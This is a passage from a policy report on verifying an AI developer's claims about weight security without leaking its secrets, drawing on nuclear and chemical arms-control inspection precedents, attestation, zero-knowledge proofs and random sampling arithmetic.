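The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) banned the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which had one. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the solution was to measure the neutrons coming out of the canister, because three warheads give a different pattern from one.

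In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings, so they did not have to rely on the indirect test alone.

START and its successor, New START, used neutron readings to answer a simpler question, which was whether an object the host called non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host's escort takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber and averages them. The object passes if its average reading is no higher than the background plus four times the square root of the background. With a background of 100 counts, the limit is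 140. If the counts vary only at random, a non-nuclear object will fail about once in 30,000 tests.

An honest host reveals almost nothing in this test, because measurements of a non-nuclear object show only background radiation. The inspectors choose where on the object to measure and watch the escort take the measurement.

A thick container could block the neutrons, so START also included a test of the container. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the escort put a small radioactive source inside and measured its radiation through the wall, then measured it again in the open at the same distance. The difference showed how much the wall absorbed.

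Inspectors used these methods in practice. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently taken a new model of detector to Russia for the first time. But Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026).

### Screens at Resende

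At its Resende plant, Brazil hid the centrifuges that most interested the inspectors. The plant enriches uranium for power stations, but centrifuges can also enrich it for bombs. The Arms Control Association reported Brazil's claim that its design was up to 30% more efficient than earlier equipment and that competitors would copy it if they saw it. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, attribute the supposed advantage to using two magnetic bearings instead of one.

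In the spring of 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant concealed. Brazil offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area. For about six months, the inspectors could do little more than monitor the flow of uranium from near the plant. In October, Brazil let them see the pipes and valves but hid the rest of the centrifuges behind panels about two metres high. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle on 25 November and said it would allow "credible inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

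Under the apparent terms reported by Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could shroud the bearings in the first of four modules but had to redesign the casings for the others. The IAEA would add containment and surveillance measures, typically seals and cameras, where uranium gas entered and left the groups of connected centrifuges. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, as Morrison notes in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

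Revealing the pipes made sense because they show how the centrifuges connect, and so whether somebody could draw off uranium by an undeclared route or rearrange the machines to enrich it further. The bearings are irrelevant to that. But inspectors could not tell from the pipes or the uranium whether Brazil was hiding a German or Pakistani design it had acquired covertly. The panels allowed rumours of such a design to persist.

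The redesigned casings are probably the most useful idea for Larch. Brazil had reportedly worried that two hours' warning of a visit would not be enough time to cover everything. A permanent casing removes that problem because it is always in place. Larch could likewise build its systems so that inspectors can get answers from them without staff having to rush to hide screens.

Measuring flows is less useful for Larch than it was at Resende. Uranium that enters a plant must either leave or stay inside, so inspectors can check that the amounts match. This check doesn't work for model weights, because a copy can leave while the original remains.

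### A box with two lights

A dismantled nuclear warhead is harder to inspect than a centrifuge because inspectors must confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full reading of its radiation could reveal the design. An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) designed one together and tried it in June 2009.

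Their device connected a radiation detector to a box of electronics. The box checked whether the radiation from a sealed container matched the declared type of material, showed the result as a green or red light, and deleted the data. For the exercise, Norway played a nuclear power called Torland that was dismantling a bomb, and Britain played inspectors from a country called Luvania. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium so nobody would learn anything dangerous.

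The light turned green all four times the inspectors used the device. They reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object through dismantlement, and Torland was satisfied that it had kept its secrets. However, the exercise exposed several weaknesses:

- Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the sensitive area, and nobody checked whether it was genuine.
- Some shrouds hid tools that the workers needed, so the inspectors could not seal them. A shrouded tool could have been a container for smuggling material out.
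- The green light showed that the declared material was present, but it could not show that the object was the bomb Torland claimed it was. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem.

Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that both teams had high confidence "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures, so that confidence is rather weak evidence. The two teams also grew friendlier as the week went on, but friendliness doesn't make a false reading less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence was easy to disrupt in a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

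The result was much worse when the host was less helpful. In December 2010 the countries swapped roles at a British nuclear weapons site, and the organisers told the host to put security first and only react to requests. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the host would not provide building plans or discuss how it had made the container. The inspectors could not judge whether the host might "spoof" the radiation reading, so they left without a workable plan for using the detector. An information barrier needs only one secret measurement, but inspectors must know a good deal about everything around it before they can trust the result.

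By 2015 the team had tested the device on plutonium samples. It checked whether the ratio of two forms of the metal exceeded an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. The team had also written the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to verify. They still called the device a research tool and warned that it would be hard to use in a real inspection. They now believed that both sides should agree on the whole design, from the data the device collects to each detail of its hardware and software.

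### What to measure instead of a server rack

A cover over a server rack hides its cables and labels, but inspectors would learn almost nothing about Larch's security by lifting a corner of it. That security depends mainly on which software the machines run and how staff have configured them. Four digital methods could replace partly lifting the cover.

Remote attestation is the closest to reading a label. It works like this:

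1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it.
3. An inspector sends a new random number, so that Larch cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the hashes against those of the approved software.

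A correct answer shows that a genuine chip has started the approved software, but not where that chip is, so Larch could forward the question from a neglected machine to a well-kept one. The hashes in the answer can also reveal that a machine runs a software version with known flaws.

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read what is inside. Attestation lets outsiders check which program is running there. Inspectors and Larch could therefore agree on a program to run in the protected area, and Larch could feed it secret records, with only the result coming out.

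That arrangement depends on the chip being secure against its owner. Larch's inspectors would have to worry about a government that controls the building and can take the chips to a laboratory for months, whereas a cloud customer mostly worries about an administrator snooping on its data. Thiergart and colleagues found that confidential computing on AI chips still does not account for that kind of physical attack.

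Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they rely on mathematics instead of tamper-resistant chips. They let someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose Larch has already sent the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to its access list. Normally Larch would have to reveal the list to show that it contains no more than 40 names. With a zero-knowledge proof, Larch produces a file that the inspectors check on their own computer. If the check succeeds, they know the committed list has at most 40 names, but they don't learn any of them.

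However, the proof covers only the list, so it would still be valid if Larch had left ten people off. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than the calculation it covers. This hardly matters for a list of 40 names, but it rules out continuous proofs about everything a very large model does.

The simplest option is an agreed checking program that reads Larch's records and returns pass or fail for each claim. Experts from both governments would read its source code. Each side would then compile the code independently and compare hashes to confirm that the two programs were identical. This is an information barrier for files, and it has the same weakness as the box with two lights, because somebody has to supply the computer.

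The agreement should also fix the questions in advance, because eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one machine among 200. If one machine is waiting for an update on the day of the visit, a program that requires every machine to match will return "fail", and Larch will have to reveal more to explain why. The agreement should therefore allow some tolerance, with a rule such as "at least 195 of 200 machines match", which would work much like the margin above background in the neutron test.

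| Method | What inspectors receive | Whose hardware they must trust | Readiness against a state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Signed hashes of the software | The chip maker's, while the host has it | On sale, but weak if the host can attack the chip physically |
| Trusted execution environment | The result of a program run on secret data | The chip maker's, while the host has it | On sale for AI chips, with the same weakness |
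| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a committed record has a stated property | Only their own | Practical for short records, but cannot show that a record is true |
| Agreed checking program | Pass or fail | That of whoever supplies the computer | Easy to write, but needs a computer both sides trust |

### Testing the claim about approved hardware

Larch could make its hardware claim much easier to check by concentrating the decision in one place. It would keep the weights encrypted and store the decryption key in a key server, which releases the key only to chips that pass attestation. The inspectors could then test that server instead of studying the whole network:

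1. The two sides agree on a list of approved chip models and software hashes.
2. The inspectors use attestation to check the key server's own software.
3. They pick several of the 200 machines by number and watch the server release the key to each.
4. Larch changes one character of the software on one of these machines and restarts it. The server should now refuse.
5. A checking program reads the log of past releases and returns "pass" if every key went to an approved chip.

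The refusal is probably the most informative step, because a server that gave the key to everybody would still pass the third step. The inspectors would learn which chips Larch uses and that it has a key server, but they wouldn't need to learn where the server is, who runs it or how the network connects to it.

This procedure tests what happens to one key, which is narrower than the claim that *only* approved hardware decrypts the weights. The weights existed unencrypted while Larch was training the model, so somebody could have kept a copy or encrypted one with a second key, and no test of the key server would find either copy.

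Larch also has an initialisation problem, because it could put an old model behind the key server and run its best one on ordinary machines. This is easier to check than it would be with a warhead, because inspectors can question a model. They could send the same random questions to the model behind the key server and to the one Larch's researchers use every day, with both set to give their most likely answer. A checking program would compare the answers and report only whether they matched, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. A match would be good evidence that the protected model is the one in use, but not that it is the only copy.

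The inspectors could confirm that the key to the working model goes only to approved hardware, at least if the host doesn't tamper with its chips. Larch should limit its claim to this. The broader claim depends on other evidence, such as the limits on what can leave the enclave.

### When the host supplies both the device and the answer

The hard case is a host that does tamper, because Larch owns the machines, its staff keep the records, and the chips may come from a company under the authority of Larch's government. If Larch is American and uses Nvidia chips, a Chinese inspector has to trust certificates from an American company, which the US government could conceivably order to certify a fake. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese developer using Chinese chips.

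A version of this problem arose under New START. The treaty required the host to supply the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm they were at the right missile silo. The host also chose the navigation system, which could be its own. The inspectors tested two receivers at two reference points with known coordinates, one chosen by each side. Each reading had to be within 12 seconds of arc of the known coordinates, about 370 metres north to south. The inspectors then kept the receivers sealed in a case until they reached the silo. Both governments also promised not to interfere with the satellite signals.

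The rules for radiation detectors were stricter. Under START, inspectors brought their own detectors. The host received a sample of each model to examine, had 30 days to decide whether to allow it, and could partly dismantle the detectors that arrived later. New START also permitted the use of the host's detectors, but only if a joint commission agreed. The inspecting side could then examine a sample, read about how it worked, partly dismantle the detectors and put its own seals on them. The host also supplied the neutron source for testing the detectors, so inspectors could use their own dosimeters to check that the source emitted neutrons.

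Larch's inspectors could copy some of this. Suppose Larch buys 20 identical computers to run the checking program. The inspectors choose one for the inspection and take the other 19 apart before any secret data has touched them. If Larch has rigged one computer, there is a 5% chance that the inspectors choose it for the inspection. If Larch has rigged two or more, the inspectors will take at least one of them apart. This works only if taking a computer apart would reveal the tampering, and a flaw that the chip's maker built into all 20 could easily escape notice. Simple, old chips would be safer than the latest ones, and they would be powerful enough for a program that compares lists.

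AI inspectors have an advantage over Luvania's 2010 team, which could not study the host's secret container. Most AI chips are commercial products, so a government can buy the same model of chip and attack it at home for as long as it likes, without learning anything about Larch. Export controls make it harder for China to buy the best American chips, so an agreement might have to provide samples.

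The other approach is for the inspectors to bring their own computer and leave it behind to be destroyed. The host, Larch's government, would examine it first, as START hosts examined detectors. The computer would run in a shielded room with no network connection and show its results on five pairs of lights, one pair for each claim. The host would destroy it afterwards. The inspectors could trust the computer because it was theirs, and the host would have little to fear from a hidden bug because it could not transmit anything or leave the site. Before the real test, the inspectors should run some records with deliberate faults through the computer to check that the host's examination had not altered it.

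This would largely solve the problem of the device, but Larch would still supply the records. Inspectors could check the satellite receivers against the surrounding landscape because silos don't move, but they would have no similar way to spot a false configuration file. Reading the settings directly from the machines, with attestation, would make a false file harder to produce, but would again require trusting the chips.

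How much this matters depends on why Larch would cheat. Forging attestations on 200 machines takes skill and money, and a company that only wanted to save on security would find it cheaper to buy the approved hardware. A government that wanted to run the model somewhere secret would have a much stronger motive, but it would find it easier to keep the 200 declared machines compliant and run the model on undeclared ones.

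## Restricted routes, escorts and access to staff

Larch claims that every export of the weights needs two approvals and that no more than 40 people have standing access. Because both claims are about people as much as machines, inspectors could learn a lot about them by walking round the offices and talking to staff. But they would also learn employees' faces, job titles and working hours, which a foreign recruiter could use.

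### What inspectors may touch and whom they may question

Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host choose the gates (paragraph 47) and has the inspectors write a plan specifying which areas they want to see and whether they will split into subgroups (paragraph 34). The escort rules are in Part II of the same annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, which apply unless Part X has a different rule. Under paragraphs 41 and 49, the host's representatives may accompany the inspectors and watch everything they do but may not delay them, so a host short of escorts has no right to keep a subgroup waiting.

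Inspecting a room from its doorway, under paragraph 50, works when inspectors are looking for something large. At Larch, this could confirm that a storeroom contains no server rack, but it could not rule out a portable drive in a drawer.

If the host admits only one inspector, under paragraph 48(g), fewer foreigners see the room, but everyone else has to rely on the account of one person, who could be mistaken, bribed or a spy. The paragraph does not specify who picks the inspector, but an AI agreement should, perhaps by having both governments approve a few people from third countries in advance. Larch's government would also need to vet the rest of the team early. Under Part II, a state can reject an inspector when the OPCW proposes the name, or make an objection later that takes effect after 30 days, but it cannot remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection.

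Under Part II, the host does most of the physical work. Inspectors may not operate a facility, so under paragraph 40 they ask its staff to carry out any operation they need to see. The host takes the photographs, and the inspectors can ask for another if one does not show what they wanted. The host's staff take the samples with inspectors present, unless the two sides have agreed that the inspectors may take them.

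Under paragraph 46, inspectors may interview anyone who works at the site, but only with the host's representatives present. The host can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the host gets the question in writing and replies. The inspectors can record any refusal in their report.

None of these measures hides an employee's name or face. The American regulations for IAEA visits, in the eCFR, list introductions of key personnel as an optional part of a company's opening briefing, but Larch should leave them out.

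### Surprise visits to centrifuge halls

The best precedent for restricting what inspectors see on a walk through a secret site comes from uranium enrichment. Inspectors had to confirm that a centrifuge plant was not making bomb-grade uranium, but a close look at the centrifuges could have taught them how to build their own. In November 1980, six holders of the technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to solve this problem (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

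*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American study by Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and methods for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and reduced them to ten strategies. In some, inspectors carried radiation detectors through the cascade hall. In others, detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall did most of the monitoring, and inspectors rarely had to go in.

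They also considered having a plant employee carry a video camera to places the inspectors named, with a clock to check how long each walk took. They rejected the idea because the plant would control the camera, and its staff could film the wrong place or object. Fixed cameras were better because inspectors could check where each one stood and what it covered.

In February 1983 the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Inspectors would enter the cascade halls a limited number of times a year, without warning, and do the rest of their work outside. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes later practice, in which inspectors typically visit 4 to 14 times a year and ask to be in the hall within two hours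 of giving notice.

Once inside, the inspectors look mainly at the pipes, for the same reasons as at Resende, and check for undeclared equipment that could feed in uranium or draw it off. They can also measure radiation through the pipe walls and wipe surfaces for traces. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label the pipes and run them overhead in clear view, or under removable floor covers, so that an inspector can trace each one. The inspectors compare what they see with reference photographs, which usually stay at the plant in a container that both sides have sealed.

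The method was still in use 26 years after the project ended, which is good evidence that hosts can accept it. The evidence that it would detect cheating is weaker. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, and hosts seldom let inspectors take uranium samples from the hall. The IAEA aims to detect the production of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium (25 kilograms of uranium-235) within a month. Fourteen visits a year would average one about every 26 days, but four would leave gaps of three months, so the agency would have to rely on other measures between visits.

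### Samples taken by the host at Parchin

In 2015 the IAEA let Iran, as the host, do much more of the work. The agency suspected that before 2004 Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons inside a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex. In February 2012 it first asked to see the location. Satellite images then showed covers over the main building, new walls, a partly replaced roof and the demolition of five other structures, according to the IAEA's final assessment (2015). Iran agreed to an arrangement for sampling in July 2015.

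IAEA inspectors usually take samples themselves by wiping surfaces with squares of cloth, but at Parchin Iranians did the wiping. Amano, the agency's director general, confirmed this in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* and vouched for the integrity of the process. In Associated Press' *UN agency*, his deputy cited video and still cameras, GPS tracking and IAEA agreement on where to sample, and said hosts had taken samples in more than 40 earlier cases. Iran's atomic energy spokesman said that no IAEA experts had been physically present.

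Defenders of the arrangement argued that the important thing was custody of the samples. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it does not matter who takes the samples if the agency designs the sampling plan and controls the samples afterwards. Hibbs and Shea (2015), in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*, expected each side to analyse its own set and to keep another under joint seal in case the results differed. Rauf (2016), in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, pointed out that sampling by the host can even prevent mistakes, because inspectors sometimes carry traces of uranium from another site on their clothes.

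However, Hibbs and Shea assumed that inspectors would watch closely, and Rauf's defence depended on inspectors being present with a direct line of sight. If the Iranian spokesman was right, neither condition was met.

The critics focused on this absence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* called the sampling a troubling precedent and noted that outsiders did not know whether inspectors had watched live video or only received recordings. The paper, as quoted in The Tower, argued that trained inspectors need to examine a building up close to find the best places to sample. It also said that inspectors had been present when hosts took samples in earlier cases. Olli Heinonen, who co-wrote the paper, had run the IAEA's safeguards department.

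South Africa offers a partial precedent, discussed in the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran*. In 1993 South Africa filmed the destruction of its nuclear test shafts for the IAEA, but inspectors visited the shafts both before and after the destruction.

Iran had said that the building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA found no trace of them in the samples. It did find two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that the building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. Heinonen complained in FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) that the agency had not reported asking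 for new samples, its normal next step after an inconclusive result.

*New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) reports that photographs from an Iranian archive that Israel later seized show a test chamber inside the building. It also identifies a smaller chamber in a second building that the inspectors had not visited. Albright and Heinonen had both criticised the 2015 arrangement, but the photographs are much stronger evidence than anything the sampling produced.

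Who took the samples therefore seems to have mattered less than the rest of the arrangement. If Iran had fully controlled the results, it would presumably have made them fit its story. It gained more from three years of building work and from keeping the inspectors to one building than from taking the samples itself. The inspectors' absence still weakened the sampling, because nobody with training could point to a patch of new plaster and ask for a sample from behind it. It also allowed opponents in the US Congress to say that Iran was inspecting itself.

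Larch should therefore expect its own staff to do the work while inspectors watch from the same room. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than that from a swab, because traces of uranium are hard to remove completely, while software can be made to display false information on a screen.

### A route through Larch

As in a centrifuge hall, what the inspectors have come to check would determine their route. They need to see the gateway between the enclave and the outside, the cables along the enclave's outer walls, and a room where an operator can demonstrate the export system. Larch could connect these with a corridor that passes no desks or whiteboards, and keep staff out of it during visits.

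Reference photographs of the gateway and cables could stay at Larch under both sides' seals, so inspectors could spot a new cable without taking a picture home. Two hours' notice would give Larch enough time to clear the corridor. Larch would send hashes of its records within 15 minutes, before inspectors arrived, so they could detect any later changes to those records.

With a fixed route, Larch also knows where inspectors will not go, so they should keep the right to look through the doorways of other rooms, including some they choose on the day.

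Inspectors' notes are harder to control. Chemical inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats, so the host is not allowed to read their papers, and they can send coded messages to headquarters. If an inspector gave employees' names to an intelligence service, the host could not prosecute unless the OPCW's Director-General waived the inspector's immunity. An AI agreement could require notebooks to stay in the sealed cabinet with the photographs, so that only an agreed report leaves the site. Inspectors would still remember what they had seen, so it is safer not to show them names or faces.

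### Labels and screens

Larch can replace each name with a role label, such as "Approver 3". Before the inspection, it would send the inspectors a hash of the list that links labels to names, so that it can't later change who each label refers to. Each person must have exactly one label, or one employee could appear in the records as two approvers.

Labels do little to hide people's identities if the inspectors can see enough of the log. As with the 200 machines, a few yes-or-no facts can single out one person. In principle, knowing who was at work on six well-chosen days is enough to tell 40 people apart. An inspector who knew that an engineer had spoken at a conference in May could look for the label that was missing that week. Larch should therefore issue new labels for each inspection and let the agreed checking program, rather than the inspectors, read the full log. With new labels,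 however, inspectors cannot compare one person's behaviour across visits.

An approver could sit behind a screen during interviews and speak through a device that disguises their voice. Inspectors might ask what the approver checks before agreeing to an export, when they last refused one, and what happens if a colleague is ill. The person could show that they are a real approver by using a physical security key to sign a random number from the inspectors.

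The screen hides the employee from the inspectors but not from Larch, whose representative would be listening under a rule like paragraph 46, so an employee who knows about a violation is unlikely to mention it. Removing the representative would encourage candour, but it would also let a foreign inspector talk privately with someone who can approve exports of the weights. Larch's government would probably refuse, with good reason. Interviews are therefore more likely to reveal carelessness, such as an approver who doesn't know what to check, than a coordinated lie.

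### Demonstrating the two approvals

Larch's operator could demonstrate the rule on the live export system, with the approvers out of sight:

1. The inspectors read out a random number, which the operator enters as the reason for the request.
2. The operator asks to copy one gigabyte of encrypted weights to a new drive. The system should refuse, because nobody has approved the request.
3. One approver agrees. The system should still refuse.
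4. The same approver tries to agree again, and the operator tries to approve the request too. Both attempts should fail.
5. A second approver agrees and the copy goes ahead. Larch then destroys the drive in front of the inspectors.
6. Larch sends its next hourly hash of the approval log. The inspectors check that the log behind the hash contains an entry with their number.

The refusals in the fourth step matter because a badly written system might count two clicks from one person as two approvals. The random number ties what the inspectors saw on the screen to a record that Larch cannot later change, somewhat like the seal on a bag of swabs. It does not prove that Larch uses the same system for its real exports.

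To test that, the checking program could compare the log with the meter readings from the outgoing line and the register of drives leaving the site. Any drive or large transfer of weights without two approvals would count as a failure. Inspectors should also ask to see the emergency route, if Larch has one, and check that using it leaves a record.

The approvers must also be different people. A fingerprint reader attached to the inspectors' computer could compare the fingerprints of everyone who holds an approver's key and report only whether any two sets matched. Larch would destroy the computer afterwards, as it would after the other tests, so no fingerprints would leave the building.

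### Counting to forty

The checking program can count the accounts with standing access and report whether there are more than 40, but this may undercount the people with access, because ten employees could share one password. Larch could make sharing harder by requiring a security key and a fingerprint at every login, with only one person's prints on file for each account. In a demonstration, an employee would try to log in with a colleague's key, and the login should fail.

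The two governments also have to agree on what standing access means. Suppose Larch gives another 100 people temporary permission that expires every evening and renews automatically each morning. Its claim would still be technically true, but almost useless. The agreement could treat anyone who had access on more than, say, 20 days in the past three months as having standing access. It should also include administrators who can give themselves access without approval, even if they have never done so.

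Several forgeries would get past the basic procedures, though some would fail a further check:

| Forgery | What the basic procedure would miss | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch builds a separate export system for visitors | The demonstration works perfectly | Real exports missing from the log that contains the inspectors' number |
| One employee holds two approvers' keys | The log shows two labels | The fingerprint comparison |
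| An approver accepts every request unread | Both approvals are genuine | An interview, or a check for approvals given within seconds |
| An administrator copies the weights without using the export system | The log contains no request | The drive register and the meter, unless the copy leaves in a pocket |
| Several people share an account | The count is still 40 | The login test, or a log showing one account at two sites at once |
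| Larch removes 20 people's access after notice | The current list is correct | The hash of the earlier list |
| A coached colleague borrows an approver's key for the interview | The signature is valid | A fingerprint check behind the screen |
| Two approvers agree to steal the weights | Every record is correct | Probably nothing in these procedures |

The last forgery is especially troublesome if the approvers are acting on orders. Larch's government could tell two of them to approve a copy for a secret military site. The export system would still work as described, and the number of people with standing access at Larch would not change. Inspectors could confirm both claims, but the rival government would not have the protection it thought it was getting.

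## Random selective access

Larch's remaining claim is that all 200 machines with access to the weights match an approved configuration. Inspectors could check this by examining every machine, but they would then learn where each one is, what hardware it contains and which software it runs. Random selective access lets them examine a few machines and draw conclusions about the rest.

### The inspectors choose

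Under paragraph 48(f) of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can ask inspectors to select "a given percentage or number of buildings of their choice". The two sides can also agree to apply this rule to exit monitoring, for example by searching only some of the lorries that leave.

A small sample can deter cheating because the host doesn't know in advance what the inspectors will pick. If they may open any 20 of Larch's 200 machines, Larch has to keep all of them in order. If Larch chose the machines, the size of the sample would hardly matter, because with ten faulty machines it could show the inspectors the other 190 and pass.

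Random selective access restricts how many places the inspectors see. The host must still answer their questions about the rest, so a team that has entered 3 of 30 buildings can ask about the other 27. The technique is unrelated to chemical sampling, where paragraph 48(e) lets the host restrict what the analysis can reveal.

Inspectors who are free to choose what they inspect can follow a good tip straight to the suspect building, which is useful at a chemical plant. At Larch, a spy on the team could use the same freedom to pick the machines most worth seeing. A random draw that neither side controls would prevent this. Each side picks a secret random number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which machines the inspectors open. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, and the agreement could treat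 a refusal to reveal a number as a refusal of access.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a site has N machines, of which d are faulty, and the inspectors examine n. The chance that they find at least one faulty machine is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of different sets of n machines that they could draw from N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of those sets with no faulty machine in them. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every fault. If the inspectors examine 20 of Larch's 200 machines, the results are as follows:

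| Faulty machines | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |

Sampling is good at catching widespread neglect. If Larch had failed to install an update on a tenth of its machines, the inspectors would very probably notice. But any of the 200 machines can reach the weights, so a thief may need only one that is badly configured, and the inspectors would miss it nine times out of ten.

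If all 20 machines pass, the inspectors can say with 90% confidence only that no more than 20 of the 200 are faulty, which is less than Larch claimed. If only one machine were faulty, they would have to examine 180 to have a 90% chance of finding it, which would defeat the purpose of sampling.

If the agreement allows up to five machines to be waiting for an update, and exactly five are, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them in 41% of visits. Inspectors who treated any failure as a violation would therefore often accuse an honest company. A failure should instead lead them to draw a second, larger sample.

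*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to audits of research contributions inside AI developers. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance takes 459 random audits, so at lower failure rates auditors have to rely on signs of risk to decide where to look. Larch's inspectors could likewise reserve a few of their 20 picks for machines they suspect, such as one that came back from repair last week. Larch would then learn something about their suspicions, and a spy on the team could choose a few of the machines.

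Even a low chance of detection may deter some cheating. With a 10% chance of getting caught, cheating isn't worthwhile if the loss from exposure is more than nine times the gain. Those odds would probably deter a company that only wants to skimp on updates, but perhaps not a government that wants secret access to the weights.

### How the IAEA sets its samples

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with stores full of similar containers. The IAEA calculates the number of items to check with a simpler formula:

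n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is again the number of items, β is the risk the agency accepts of missing the violation, and D is the number of faulty items it wants to be able to catch. For 200 items, 10 of them faulty, and a 10% chance of missing them all, the formula gives a sample of 42 and the exact calculation gives 41. Krieger and Burr, two of the agency's statisticians, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method never needs a larger sample in the cases that matter for safeguards, and saves at most three items.

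The IAEA commonly works to one of three detection levels. Applied to Larch, they give these sample sizes:

| IAEA level | Chance of detection | Sample if 10 machines are faulty | Sample if one machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5 | 40 |
| Medium | 50% | 14 | 100 |
| High | 90% | 42 | 180 |

The agency can often use the smaller samples because it sets D by the amount of material a state would need to take. If each container holds 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235, a state must empty ten to get the 25 kilograms that count as a bomb's worth. It could take a little from many containers instead, but then more would be faulty. The missing amounts would also be smaller and harder to measure, so the agency divides its sample between quick tests and more precise ones.

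Model weights have no such minimum. A thief may get the whole model from one machine, so D is 1 and the sample sizes in the last column apply. This is the main reason nuclear sampling practice transfers poorly to an inspection of Larch.

All these figures also assume that inspectors recognise every faulty item they examine. The IAEA estimates the chance of selecting a faulty item separately from the chance of identifying it, then combines the two. If Larch's inspectors recognised only 80% of the faulty machines they opened, their chance of catching at least one of ten would fall from 66% to 57%. Some forms of tampering may be visible only if someone takes the hardware apart, which is practical only for a sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such destructive tests belong to the highest of the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues.

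Inspectors can choose dates at random as well as objects. The IAEA does this at fuel fabrication plants, where it carries out short-notice inspections. The operator regularly files data about its work in a "mailbox", so the declarations already exist when inspectors arrive to check them. Larch's hourly hashes would serve the same purpose.

Those hashes matter because inspectors see only the state of the machines on the day they visit. Suppose one machine lacks a control for three days in a year, and inspectors make 12 visits on random dates, examining 20 machines each time. Their chance of examining that machine during those three days is about 1%. The records last much longer than the fault, so checking them is far more likely to reveal it, provided Larch recorded it honestly.

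Larch could also move a well-kept machine between its three sites to wherever the inspectors were. The IAEA inspects several nuclear plants at once to guard against a state moving the same material between them to have it counted twice, and Larch's inspectors could do the same. They could also require each selected machine to identify itself by remote attestation within minutes of the draw, although attestation does not reveal where the machine is.

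### Ten visits later

If inspectors pick a new random 10% of the machines at each visit, they will have seen about 65% of them after ten visits. With monthly visits, a rival's inspectors could learn the details of about 130 machines in less than a year.

The table compares this plan with two less intrusive ones, on the assumption that any faults last for all ten visits and that Larch doesn't adapt to the plan.

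| Machines examined at each visit | Seen after ten visits | Chance of finding one faulty machine | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, drawn afresh | About 130 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 5, drawn afresh | About 45 | 22% | 93% |
| The same 20 | 20 | 10% | 66% |

Small samples are surprisingly good at detecting widespread neglect. Over repeated visits, inspectors who check five machines each time would see fewer than a quarter of the total but would still very probably find at least one of ten lasting faults. The method is slow, however, because a single visit has only a 23% chance of finding any of them.

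If only one machine is faulty, the inspectors' chance of detecting it equals the share of machines they examine, because they find the fault only if they examine that machine. A smaller sample therefore helps protect Larch's secrets, but it reduces the chance of finding the fault in proportion.

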